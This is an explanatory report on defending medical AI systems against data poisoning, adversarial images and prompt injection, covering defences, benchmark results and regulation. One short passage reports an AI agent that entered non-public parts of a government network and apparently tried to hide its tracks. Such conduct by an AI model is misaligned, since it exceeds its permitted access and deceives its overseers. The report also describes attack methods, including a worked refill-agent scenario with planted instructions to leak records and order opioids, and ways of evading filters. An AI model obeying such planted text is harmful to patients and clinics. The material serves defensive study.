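The number of false alarms varied by chance between runs. In five runs on entirely clean photographs, the tool flagged 1,731 of 50,000 images in one, 1,499 in another and none in the other three. Flagging an image only when both methods agreed was a possible remedy, but it could also reduce detection. In one X-ray run with no false alarms to remove, detection fell from 100 to 61.7 per cent.

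A hospital that buys a finished classifier could rarely use this tool, which requires the training images as well as the model. The vendor could run it, but would be checking its own product. The results also don't show whether the tool works against clean-label poisoning or on real X-rays at full size.

### Ranking instructions by source

Language models need a different kind of training because the attack can be an ordinary sentence. Developers teach them to follow the system prompt first and the user second. Web pages, documents and tool results rank last and should have no authority to give orders. Training conversations put these sources in conflict. For example, a user might ask for a summary of a letter that contains an order to do something else, and developers reward the model for writing the summary and ignoring the order.

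This makes a model less likely to follow instructions from the wrong source, but it can still happen. Ye and colleagues found that the style of a passage could outweigh its label inside a model, so a model that has learned the ranking may still misplace a passage within it.

Some AI companies publish injection test results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. The scores mean little without the number of attempts. VentureBeat reports these figures from the card for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic published in February 2026.

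| Task | Extra safeguards | Attempts allowed | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | No | 200 | 0 |
| Operating a graphical interface | No | 1 | 17.8 |
| Operating a graphical interface | No | 200 | 78.6 |
| Operating a graphical interface | Yes | 200 | 57.1 |

The same model was therefore very safe in one job and unsafe in another. The work of a hospital agent that clicks through a patient record on screen is more like the second job.

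By June, Anthropic had a newer generation of models. In coding tests with adaptive attacks and 200 attempts per scenario, the attack success rate was 0.41 per cent for Claude Fable 5 and 2.09 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8, according to Digital Applied (2026). Anthropic also reported that Mythos 5, a model closely related to Fable 5, had the best result yet on a prompt-injection test from the security company Gray Swan. That result is stronger evidence because an outside company designed the test.

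Scores from different cards may not be comparable. Opus 4.8 is newer than Opus 4.6 but scored worse on coding, at 2.09 per cent rather than zero. A harder test is a more likely reason than a weaker model. The June figures are also two releases old, since Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the current versions on 9 November.

### A 1 per cent success rate over many attempts

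A rate of 1 per cent sounds safe, but repeated attempts add up here too. If they are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success (%) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 |
| 100 | 63 |
| 200 | 87 |
| 500 | 99 |

Attempts are often not independent, which means that one failure helps predict the result of the next attempt. Suppose an attack always works on 1 per cent of tasks and never on the others. The overall success rate is 1 per cent, but an attacker who repeats the attack 100 times on the same task still has only a 1 per cent chance of success.

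Real systems lie between these extremes. If each attempt on Opus 4.6 had an independent 17.8 per cent chance of success, 20 attempts would have succeeded at least once in 98 per cent of cases. The actual rate after 200 attempts was 78.6 per cent, so some tasks must have been much harder to attack than others. A hospital that blocks a sender after three suspicious letters also removes most of the benefit of repeated attempts.

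Blocking one sender does little against an attacker who tries each victim only once. If he sends a letter to 10,000 clinics and the attack works on 1 per cent of their assistants, he can expect an average of 100 successes, whether or not the outcomes are independent. A thief who will take any clinic's patient records is in a much better position than one who needs a particular person's records.

### Safety reminders

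Adding a warning to a model's prompt is far cheaper than retraining the model. *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a study led by Mount Sinai, a New York health system, and published in *Communications Medicine* in September. The researchers tested 20 models with public parameters. They gave the models prepared instructions that conflicted with a patient's safety and had them choose between safe and potentially harmful actions. Short reminders encouraged the models to verify such instructions or pass them to someone else.

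The reminders reduced harmful choices from 16.6 to 10.1 per cent overall, a relative drop of about 39 per cent, and helped 19 of the 20 models. The researchers collected more than 10 million answers, but these came from repeated runs of only 601 cases. They had generated 501 from 50 templates and based the other 100 on a database of hospital records.

One safe answer was poor evidence that the next would be safe. When the researchers ran the same case ten times under the same conditions, the type of answer stayed the same in 80.4 per cent of these groups of ten runs. Some of the other groups included both safe and harmful choices. A hospital that tests a reminder should therefore run each case many times.

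An earlier experiment found a similar benefit when the input contained a false statement rather than an unsafe order. A one-line caution nearly halved chatbots' elaboration on false medical details, according to Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation* (August 2025).

Neither study tested an attacker who tries to overcome the reminder, and similar instructions helped less in other experiments. A reminder about ethical standards helped only one of the four models that Clusmann and colleagues attacked with text in medical images. The fixed instruction in the GEO Defender test lowered attack success by about 3 points. A vague appeal to be careful gives a model no way to tell a false guideline from a true one. The more successful warnings gave the model a specific task, which was to check a request, look for papers that cite a dataset, or list the evidence against a product.

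Reminders do not protect against a system's owner, because the owner writes the system prompt. A vendor paid to favour one drug, as Practice Fusion was, can leave the reminder out.

### Attackers who know the defence

Researchers tested most of these defences against attacks that already existed. Suppose a filter blocks 950 of 1,000 known attacks. Its makers can truthfully report a 95 per cent detection rate, but that rate applies only to attackers who don't adapt after a failure. An attacker who can test texts against the filter will discard the 950 that fail and use the other 50, and the filter will stop almost none of those.

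In October 2025, researchers who designed adaptive attacks against a dozen published defences for language models reported that they had beaten most of them.

The tests described here vary in how far they allowed for attackers who adapt to the defence. The June coding scores came from adaptive attacks, but the backdoor tool was tested only against a standard trigger. GEO Defender was tested against four rewriting methods that its makers had not used in training. That is a better test than reusing familiar methods, but none of the four was designed to beat it.

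Yu and colleagues shortened the promotional texts until the listings were no longer than honest ones, which left less persuasion for the SCI-Defense filter to detect. Without the filter, these attacks put their product in the top three in 17.5 to 19 per cent of cases. The filter lowered that only to between 15 and 19 per cent. A stricter setting cut the success of one version from 17.5 to 5.4 per cent, but raised the false alarm rate for honest texts from 1.2 to 2.5 per cent.

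However, a seller who shortened his text to evade the filter lost most of the benefit of cheating. On the same queries, the full-length texts had reached the top three in 51 per cent of cases without the filter. The filter therefore limited the seller's gain even when it failed to detect his text.

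## Designs that limit what a misled system can do

An attacker who adapts can often get past filters and special training, so some engineers assume that a model will sometimes be fooled and try to limit the harm. They can prove that small changes to an image will not change a classifier's answer. They can also keep untrusted text from influencing what an agent decides to do, or withhold the tools and data an attacker would need.

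### A vote among noisy copies

Randomised smoothing makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, has an ordinary classifier label them all, and reports the most common label. An attacker's change shifts every copy by the same small amount, much less than the noise does. The noisy copies of the altered image therefore largely overlap with those of the original, which limits how much the share of copies given each label can change.

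Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved exactly how far. No change smaller than R can alter the winning label, where

R = (s/2) × (F(pA) − F(pB))

Here s is the noise level, pA the winning label's share of the vote and pB the runner-up's. F is the inverse of the normal distribution function, which turns a share into a number of standard deviations. F(0.5) is 0, for example, and F(0.9) is about 1.28. With a noise level of 0.5 and vote shares of 0.9 and 0.1,

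R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.64

The size of a change to an image is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to its values. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, three for each pixel. If an attacker spreads a change of size 0.64 evenly, each value moves by 0.64/√150,528, or about 0.0017, which is less than half of one brightness step out of 255.

The attack on the simple chest classifier described earlier changed every pixel by two steps. The same change to a colour image would have a size of 3.0. Cohen and colleagues tested their method on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs in 1,000 categories. The table shows how quickly the protection disappears as the changes get larger.

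| Size of change | Correct on unaltered photographs (%) | Correct, with proof (%) | Noise level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67 | 49 | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57 | 37 | 0.5 |
| 2.0 | 57 | 19 | 0.5 |
| 3.0 | 44 | 12 | 1.0 |

A better formula would not help, because the researchers also proved that vote shares alone cannot justify a larger R.

The proof is also slow to compute. The software has to estimate the vote shares from a sample, and Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies, which took 110 seconds per photograph. Even then, there was up to a 0.1 per cent chance that the stated radius was too large. Giving an answer without a radius took only 100 copies and 0.15 seconds, but the software gave no answer 12 per cent of the time because the vote was too close. An attacker can force a close vote. If an insurer sent those claims to a human reviewer, the attack would lengthen the review queue but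 gain a fraudster little else.

Randomised smoothing does not protect against large changes to a small part of an image. A patch 50 pixels wide that shifts each value by half the brightness range is a change of size 43, far beyond any radius in the table. The proof also doesn't cover an added tumour or another patient's scan. It holds for any classifier, including a poisoned one, so it can certify a wrong answer that a poisoner chose. It doesn't cover instructions hidden in a letter, which need a different kind of limit.

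### Keeping untrusted text away from the plan

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, published in 2025, builds on a proposal by the programmer Simon Willison to divide an agent's work between two language models. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, illustrate it with an agent that has to find Bob's email address in a group chat and send him the time of a meeting:

1. A planning model reads the user's request and writes a short program. It has not seen the chat.
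2. Ordinary software runs the program. It fetches the chat messages and stores them in a variable that the planning model cannot read.
3. A second, quarantined model reads the messages and returns an email address. It has no tools.
4. The software labels each value with its source and with who may read it.
5. Before each tool runs, a policy checks these labels and allows or refuses the action.

A message in the chat might contain an instruction to forward the user's files to a stranger. Even if the quarantined model follows it, the model can only return a value, and the program has no step that forwards files. The planted text could still make the model return the stranger's address instead of Bob's. Step 5 is meant to prevent this, for example with a policy against sending to an address taken from an untrusted source.

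Most tests of such designs use AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks with planted instructions. CaMeL, one such design, stopped nearly all of the benchmark's attacks, according to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025). Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, report that it completed 67 per cent of the tasks. They blame many of the failures on policies that treat all untrusted data as equally dangerous.

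In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran CaMeL on the banking tasks and found that turning on the policy checks halved the number it completed. FIDES, a similar system, shows the same trade-off between security and task completion in more detail. It lets the planning model see only very limited answers from the quarantined model, such as a yes or no, which are too short to carry an instruction. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) gives these percentages of tasks completed with GPT-4o when nobody was attacking.

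| System | Office | Travel | Banking | Messaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with policy checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with policy checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

The ordinary agent let 152 attacks through, but with policy checks neither system let any through. Some of the lost usefulness is unavoidable because many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which is what an attacker wants it to do.

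Stronger models recover part of the loss in completed tasks. FIDES completed 68 per cent of the travel tasks with o1, compared with 41 per cent with a weaker model. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with newer models on multi-step professional tasks. CaMeL reduced the share of tasks completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. These tests ran without CaMeL's policy checks, so the full loss could be larger.

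They also found a gap when several agents work together. In their example, three agents each ran CaMeL. One read a database of job applicants, a second coordinated the work, and a third sent a summary to a colleague. The coordinator put the summary into its request to the third agent, whose planning model treated the whole request as trusted. An instruction planted in the database therefore reached that planning model, and the applicants' details went to an outside address.

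Their remedy is to pass instructions and data between agents separately. On a version of AgentDojo for teams of agents, attacks succeeded in 12.9 per cent of cases without CaMeL, in 0.2 per cent with CaMeL in each agent, and in none with the remedy. GPT-5.5 resisted all of these standard attacks without CaMeL, but the researchers warn that stronger, adaptive attacks might still succeed against it.

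Nikolaou and colleagues check the whole plan before any tool runs, so a clinic could reject any plan that sends a prescription before a doctor has approved it. Because the check treats loops cautiously, it may reject some safe plans. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) extends the method to agents that operate a computer screen, and the plan is written before the agent sees anything on the screen.

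Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's labels can miss secrets. In a simplified version of their example, a program sets a variable to "yes" and changes it to "no" if a patient's test is negative. CaMeL marks the variable as secret only if the change happens. After a positive test the variable stays "yes" and unmarked, and a later step can send an email that reveals the result. An attacker can't write the plan, so he would have to find one that already has this structure. Garby and colleagues built an alternative with computer-checked proofs that its labels have no such gaps. On the banking tasks it was about as useful as CaMeL without policy checks, and two of 1,296 attacks succeeded.

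Slowness remains a drawback. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL significantly slower than filters or protective prompts, partly because it writes a program for each task. Tallam and Miller estimate that the quarantined model could take more than ten seconds to read ten emails.

### Permissions, approval and logs

A simpler approach is to restrict what an agent may combine. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) allows an agent at most two of these three abilities in one session, unless a person supervises it:

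- It processes untrusted input.
- It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

A thief who wants to steal data through a planted instruction needs all three. The theft fails if the agent can read strangers' web pages and send messages but has no access to private data, or if it can read strangers' emails and private files but cannot send them anywhere. The rule is easy to apply to a travel assistant but awkward for email. A commentary also titled *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) points out that an inbox holds both untrusted and private messages, which no software can reliably separate. It also raises the question of whether writing to the agent's own memory counts as a change. It should, because memory poisoning can carry an attack into a later session where the agent has different abilities.

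When an agent needs all three abilities, Meta recommends that a person approve its actions. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, warn that tired or overloaded reviewers may approve unsafe actions. Tallam and Miller would therefore require full approval only for actions that are visible outside the organisation or hard to undo, such as payments, and let the agent read a calendar freely.

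Restricting a system to a fixed list of actions requires less vigilance. In the strictest design that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe, the model only matches a request to one of several prepared actions and never sees the result. A customer service bot, for example, might only be able to look up an order or open the password page. Planted text can trigger the wrong action on the list but can't add a new one. Engineers can also restrict an agent to a list of approved internet addresses.

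After an attack succeeds, a log of every input, plan and tool call lets staff find out what happened, and rollback restores the earlier state. A clinic can delete a draft or cancel an order, but it can't take back an email it has sent or a tablet a patient has swallowed, so those steps need approval beforehand.

### A refill agent under attack

Suppose a clinic has an agent that reads patients' messages and drafts prescription refills. Under the scoring guide in *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a refill must name the right drug and pharmacy, and the patient must be eligible for it. The agent could have broad powers like those in *PhysicianBench* (2026), a test built on a realistic record system, where agents can read notes and laboratory results, order drugs and write to patients.

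A patient asks for more blood-pressure tablets and pastes in text from a discount website. The text contains hidden instructions to email his medication list to an outside address, order an opioid, and use a pharmacy the attacker owns. It also includes a false statement that his latest blood test was normal.

Without limits, one model reads all of this with access to every tool. If it follows the planted instructions, it will have sent the list outside the clinic and entered the opioid order in the record before anyone checks.

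With limits, the planning model writes the following program before the software opens the message:

1. Fetch the message and the patient's current medication list.
2. Have the quarantined model choose which drug on the list the patient wants, or "none".
3. Take the dose and pharmacy from the record.
4. Check the last refill date and blood test in the record.
5. Save a draft for a doctor to approve.

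If the patient takes eight drugs, the planted text can produce only nine results in step 2. The table traces each part of the attack.

| Planted text | Limit that stops it | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Email the medication list | No email step in the plan; unknown addresses blocked | None by this route |
| Order an opioid | Choice restricted to current drugs; opioids barred from automatic drafts | Draft may name the wrong current drug |
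| Use the attacker's pharmacy | Pharmacy taken from the record | Patients who really change pharmacy must contact staff |
| Claim a normal blood test | Result taken from the record | Doctor may believe the message if the record has no recent test |

Each limit leaves a gap if the clinic relies on it alone. A doctor's approval of the draft would not stop the email, because the agent could send it while preparing the draft. A list of allowed addresses would stop the email but not the opioid order. A fixed plan would stop both, but if the plan took the pharmacy's name from the message, the planted text could still change the pharmacy. A policy check on labels would then have to refuse a pharmacy name that came from an untrusted source.

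The doctor should see the original message and the record beside the draft. If she notices a wrong drug, staff can search the log for the same planted text in other patients' messages and cancel any orders pharmacies have not yet filled.

### Evidence from working systems

Utah's prescription pilot already uses one of these limits, a fixed list of drugs. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) gives a fuller account, covering nine agents in use at a health technology company over 90 days. One agent had 12 access keys in a startup file, and any program on another agent's machine could read the credentials stored there. An auditing agent found four serious problems of this kind, and the company fixed them.

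In the design Maiti describes, a separate program holds the keys and adds them to outgoing requests, so a hijacked agent has none to steal. Each agent can contact only addresses on an approved list, though an attacker might still move data through a permitted service such as GitHub, where anyone can open an account. The agents also run in a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what they can do to the machine. It adds 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new connection, which is negligible compared with the 500 to 3,000 milliseconds the model takes to answer.

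Maiti is an executive in the industry, and the results concern flaws found and repaired rather than attacks stopped. Still, they suggest that a health company can put such controls in place, and that agents in real use can lack basic ones.

### False content, lost usefulness and dishonest owners

Kearns tested such limits by redesigning the medical report application he had attacked, giving each agent only the tools its task required. Attacks through the patient record still succeeded 25 per cent of the time, down from 42, and attacks through reference X-rays 10 per cent of the time, down from 31. Report accuracy rose from 72.5 to 86.5 per cent, so limits don't always make a system less useful.

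The restrictions mostly reduced attacks that tried to do more than alter the report. Attempts to disclose data or misuse tools succeeded in 2.5 per cent of trials, down from 21.7 per cent, and no patient's record leaked. But 32 of the 35 attacks that still worked changed the Covid-19 diagnosis. Kearns grouped the attacks by aim only after seeing the results, which makes the split less certain. It is still plausible, because no permission could stop this agent from writing a diagnosis. Meta likewise says its rule is not meant to prevent misinformation in an agent's answers.

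Designers can at least limit the effect of false content to the item it came with. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest that a shopping assistant use a separate model to read each review and fill in fixed categories such as "good price", which ordinary software then adds up. A dishonest reviewer can still praise the product under review, but cannot instruct the assistant to ignore a rival product. They propose the same for job applications. In a medical chatbot, a fixed form for symptoms leaves no room for instructions, though a patient can still lie about the symptoms.

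These limits make the system less useful for honest users with unusual requests. The refill agent cannot tell a patient who has moved and wants a different pharmacy from the attacker. The clinic can have staff handle these requests, but if there are many, it loses much of the time the agent was supposed to save and may be tempted to loosen the limits.

None of these designs restrains a dishonest owner, because the owner writes the plan, the policies and the list of permitted actions. Practice Fusion's rigged pain alert used a fixed menu. A refill system could follow its plan and still favour a sponsor's drug if the vendor had written that preference into the plan. The log would record this, but the record would help only if somebody outside the company could read it.

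## Rules, audits and what hospitals have in place

When an owner writes an agent's plan and keeps its log, only an outsider can restrain that owner, and the outsider usually needs legal authority to investigate. Laws can also require vendors and hospitals to protect their systems against other attackers. The table lists the main American and European rules and their status in December 2026.

| Rule | Whom it binds | What it demands | In force? |
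|---|---|---|---|
| Section 524B of the US food and drug law | Companies applying to sell a connected medical device | A plan for finding and fixing security flaws | Yes |
| US health privacy security rule | Health care providers, insurers and their contractors | Protection of electronic patient data | Yes, but its revision is only a proposal |
| US Anti-Kickback Statute | Anyone who offers or takes a reward for a recommendation | No rewards for recommending products that federal health programmes pay for | Yes |
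| US False Claims Act | Anyone who bills the federal government or causes such a bill | No knowingly false claims | Yes |
| US Federal Trade Commission Act | Most businesses | No unfair or deceptive practices | Yes |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Measures against data poisoning and adversarial examples | No, starts in December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU medical device regulation | Device makers | Security, including protection against unauthorised access | Yes |

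Article 15 is the only rule in the table that names data poisoning and adversarial examples, and it does not apply yet.

### Connected medical devices in the United States

Congress passed section 524B in December 2022. It covers "cyber devices", which contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. Under *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices*, guidance that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued in February 2026, even a USB port that a technician uses for servicing counts as the ability to connect to the internet. The X-ray classifier in the imaginary hospital would almost certainly qualify as a cyber device.

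A company that applies to sell such a device must submit a plan for handling security flaws after the sale, including a way for outsiders to report them. It must also release patches and supply a list of the device's software components. The list would help a hospital find out whether any of its devices contain a tampered-with code library. These duties apply to the applicant, not the hospital.

The guidance itself is not binding. It recommends regular security testing, for example every year. It also recommends that manufacturers that hire outside testers submit the original report, which makes it harder to leave out an embarrassing result.

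These duties work best for flaws that can be patched. A classifier's sensitivity to faint changes in an image is harder to fix, because adversarial training can make the classifier less accurate on ordinary scans. The law requires "reasonable assurance" of security but sets no limit on how often an attack may succeed.

The FDA addressed attacks on AI more directly in a January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. Hunton's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Managing Cybersecurity Risks Affecting AI-Enabled Devices* lists data poisoning and model theft among the threats in the draft. According to the security vendor Blue Goat Cyber, the draft gives seven examples of risks, including evasion, which is NIST's term for attacks with adversarial examples. Blue Goat Cyber still described the document as a draft in 2026.

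In August 2026 the FDA (2026) also published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. The FDA asked how it should assess the devices' risks and monitor them after sale, but the paper creates no duties. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the FDA received more than 500 comments.

### Clinical software that escapes review

Some clinical software doesn't go through FDA review because Congress excluded certain decision support software from the legal definition of a medical device in 2016. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) introduces the agency's latest guidance on that exclusion. To qualify, software must not analyse medical images, and it must give its recommendations to a health professional. As Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains, it must also let the professional review the basis for a recommendation, so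 that they don't rely primarily on the software.

Under the last condition, the doctor is the safeguard. Barrit and colleagues found that a hostile model could steer physicians into harmful choices about half the time.

The January 2026 guidance also relaxed the treatment of software that recommends a single option. According to FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, the 2022 version treated such software as a device because it did not offer the doctor a list of options. The FDA now intends not to enforce the device rules if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other conditions. Arnold & Porter note that the agency does not define the phrase. In practice, the vendor will be the first to decide whether a second option is appropriate, and a vendor with a sponsor has a reason to rule one out.

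Practice Fusion's pain alert offered nine options, so the single-option rule would not have applied to it even in 2022. A regulator could have objected that doctors had no way to review the basis for the menu, because it omitted the official advice on opioids, but someone would first have had to examine the alert.

The 2016 law also excludes software for administrative work such as billing. In the imaginary hospital, the FDA would therefore review the classifier but not the billing agent, even though the agent is the more attractive target for a thief because it has access to patient records and can send messages.

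### Patient data

The security rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) covers the billing agent. It requires hospitals, insurers and their contractors to analyse the risks to electronic patient data and protect its confidentiality, integrity and availability. An agent that sends records to a stranger breaches confidentiality, and one that writes a planted diagnosis into a record damages integrity. A chatbot that recommends a sponsor's drug without disclosing or changing any patient data falls outside the rule.

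In January 2025 the US Department of Health and Human Services proposed a stricter version of the HIPAA Security Rule, *HIPAA Security Rule To Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information* (2025). Hospitals can currently leave data unencrypted if they document a good reason, but the proposal would remove most of that freedom. Encryption would make it much harder for an intruder to alter scans as they leave the scanner, an attack Mirsky and colleagues showed was possible.

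JD Supra's *AI Meets HIPAA Security* emphasises that, under the proposal, hospitals would have to keep an inventory of their technology, including any AI that handles patient data, and consider AI in their risk analysis. The law firm McGuireWoods points out that the department could have set new ground rules for AI but asked for more information instead. Many hospitals apparently don't know which AI tools they have. The proposal would require them to find out, but it contains no special test for poisoning or prompt injection. Contractors would also have to confirm to their customers every year that they comply.

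The government had planned to finish revising the HIPAA Security Rule in May 2026 but now lists the revision as a long-term action, with a projected date of July 2027, according to McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (2026). The existing rule remains in effect, according to HHS's *HIPAA Security Rule NPRM*.

Makers of health-records software also want the proposed rule changed. In *HIPAA Security NPRM "Authoritative Sources"* (2026), the EHR Association, which represents them, objects that the rule would require encryption to meet "prevailing cryptographic standards" without naming any.

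### Payments, false claims and hidden promotion

The Anti-Kickback Statute covers dishonest owners, whom security rules miss. Under the statute, it is a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to knowingly pay or accept anything of value for recommending a product that a federal programme such as Medicare will pay for. The law applies whether the recommendation comes from a doctor, a fixed menu or a language model, and both the sponsor and the software company can be guilty. The government used this law against Practice Fusion.

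The statute does not apply to supplements that patients buy with their own money, such as the ginseng in the chatbot experiment. It also does not cover a seller who plants text in an AI system's reference material, because the seller pays nobody for the recommendation and so gives no kickback.

The False Claims Act covers the clinic that alters a photograph of a mole, provided a federal programme pays the bill. The government can recover three times its loss plus a penalty of more than $14,000 for each claim. For a single false claim of $500 that comes to at least

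3 × $500 + $14,000 = $15,500

which is not far below the invented loss of $20,000 in the mole example. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, so a clinic that never checks the codes its software proposes could be liable even if nobody there meant to cheat.

Insiders have a reason to report such fraud, because a private person can sue on the government's behalf and usually keeps 15 to 30 per cent of the money recovered. This may be the best legal protection against a rigged model, since an engineer at the vendor can read the system prompt that doctors never see.

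The government has begun using the same act against poor security. Morgan Lewis' *From Vulnerability to Violation* (2025) connects this with the FDA's device requirements. In July 2025 the gene-sequencing company Illumina agreed to pay $9.8 million to settle allegations that it had sold federal agencies systems with security weaknesses. The Justice Department argued that the claims were false even if nobody had broken into the systems. Illumina did not admit liability, and the settlement doesn't show whether a court would accept the government's reading of the law.

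Consumer law has to deal with most of the remaining promotion. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against practices that are likely to mislead consumers, including undisclosed paid endorsements. Since October 2024, an FTC rule has also banned fake customer reviews and company-run review sites that pose as independent. Two of the techniques in the shopping experiments, the invented review and the fake buyer's guide, would break this rule if a real seller used them.

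The FTC did not anticipate hidden instructions when it wrote its rule on reviews, so the rule applies to them less clearly. A seller could argue that he addressed a machine and that no consumer read his words. The FTC could reply that he wrote them to mislead the consumer through the machine, which seems the better argument.

### European rules

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to change their use, output or performance. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against poisoned training data, tampered components and inputs designed to make a model err. The article does not name prompt injection, but the category of inputs designed to make a model err is broad enough to include it. The requirement does not cover manipulation by the system's owner, who is not an unauthorised third party.

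The article was due to apply to some systems in August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which changed the AI Act in July, postponed it because the technical standards companies need to comply were late. The new date is 2 December 2027 for systems the act lists by purpose, such as those that sort emergency patients, set prices for health insurance or screen job applicants. For AI in medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028.

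MedTech Europe, a device industry trade body, had wanted more than a delay. It had argued for applying the high-risk requirements through the existing device regulation, so that companies would follow a single procedure. In *AI Act deal lands* (2026), it complains that industrial AI won an exemption while medical technology did not.

According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a system already on the market when the rules take effect has to comply with Article 15 only if its provider substantially modifies it later. A hospital could therefore buy a classifier in July 2028 and use it for years without the provider having to meet the requirement. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if they are not modified.

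The EU's medical device regulation, in force since 2021, requires manufacturers to consider information security when they develop software and to specify protection against unauthorised access. It treats most software that informs a diagnosis or treatment as risky enough to need an outside assessor, so less clinical software goes unreviewed than under American law. But it has no separate requirements for poisoning or adversarial examples.

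The AI Act already restricts dishonest owners to some extent. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in a way likely to cause significant harm. The ban might cover a chatbot whose owner is paid to make it push opioids, but it would not cover one that steers readers towards a sponsored novel.

### What surveys of hospitals measure

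Rules help only if a hospital knows which AI tools its staff use. *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026), an Axios report from October, describes a survey of 250 health security and AI strategy officials for Imprivata, a digital security company. Of those surveyed, 72 per cent said AI tools or agents were being deployed without formal approval from the IT department. Twenty-eight per cent of organisations already used agents regularly, and another 44 per cent were testing them.

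The first figure may overstate the problem, because a manager who knows of one doctor using an unapproved note-taking app could give the same answer as one whose hospital has a hundred such tools. Imprivata also sells products for controlling access, so it benefits if hospitals are worried. Even so, the survey would have to be badly wrong for the problem to be rare, and a hospital can't restrict the permissions of an agent it doesn't know about.

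In 2024, an AI agent disclosed patient information at an Ontario hospital without an attacker's involvement. The agent, from the transcription service Otter, joined a meeting of physicians through an old recurring calendar invitation. It transcribed their discussion of seven patients and emailed a summary to the 65 people on the invitation, some of whom no longer worked at the hospital. Bettelheim also reports that in the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent researching health spending entered non-public parts of an Australian government network. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, says the agent appeared to try to conceal its tracks.

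Both cases show that an agent can reach confidential health information without anyone intending it. Neither was a hijacking, because nobody had planted an instruction, but a thief who took over such an agent would have the same access. Sean Kelly, Imprivata's chief medical officer, suggests giving each agent credentials that work only for one task and a limited time. Such credentials would have kept the Otter agent out of later meetings if they had expired when the original meeting ended.

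*Healthcare firms fail to monitor AI tools* (Geller, 2026) reports similar findings from DNSFilter, another security company, which concluded that health care firms recognise risks such as improper use by employees but do too little to make sure the tools work properly, partly because security teams are overstretched. Small rural hospitals probably have the most difficulty. Bettelheim notes that they may need AI most, and that states are using federal rural health money to pay for more of it.

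Figures on cyberattacks show that health care is a profitable target but contain little about manipulated AI. *Healthcare Cyberattacks Increasing and Having a Greater Impact on Patient Care* (Alder, 2026) summarises research by the security company Proofpoint and the Ponemon Institute that found attacks becoming more frequent and more expensive. According to Saul Ewing's *Three Healthcare Cybersecurity Items*, IBM studied 602 organisations that suffered data breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. Breaches in health care cost an average of $6.64 million, the most of any industry. IBM also reported a 56 per cent rise in "AI-driven attacks", meaning attacks that criminals carry out with AI rather than attacks on a hospital's AI.

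A survey of hospitals' protection would have to ask how many test their AI tools with planted instructions before use and how many repeat the test after an update. The Imprivata figures that Bettelheim reports cover the earlier steps of approval and adoption, and a hospital can formally approve an agent that follows any instructions planted in a letter it reads.

### A checklist and who has to carry it out

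Goh, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, propose what a hospital should do before and after it starts using a language model. Before use, it should confirm where the training data and the model came from, have the model tested for backdoors, and limit it to a clearly defined job. Afterwards, each request should pass through four checks:

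1. Identify the user and limit how many requests they can send.
2. Screen the input, including letters and web pages, for known attacks.
3. Check that any action the model requests is one it has permission to take.
4. Have a clinician approve important actions, such as changing a record.

The article is an opinion piece, and Goh and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested the framework in a real hospital. The framework's first two checks are the weakest against manipulation for profit. A screen for known attacks will miss a false guideline written in ordinary medical prose, and a patient with a valid login can still paste in misleading text.

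They also suggest that testing a poisoned model on realistic clinical cases could expose its flawed reasoning. That may work for a model that is wrong about medicine in general, but a model with a backdoor could pass any number of cases that lack the trigger. Further training does not reliably remove backdoors either. Goh and colleagues cite Anthropic research in which backdoors remained after the main methods developers use to make models safe.

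The checklist's most useful feature is that it assigns each of its 16 items to somebody. Developers alone are responsible for four. The hospital's security staff, managers or clinicians are at least partly responsible for the other 12, including an independent test for backdoors. A large teaching hospital might be able to run that test, but a rural clinic that rents a model over the internet has neither the specialists nor access to the model's parameters. It would have to rely on the vendor's word or pay an outside auditor.

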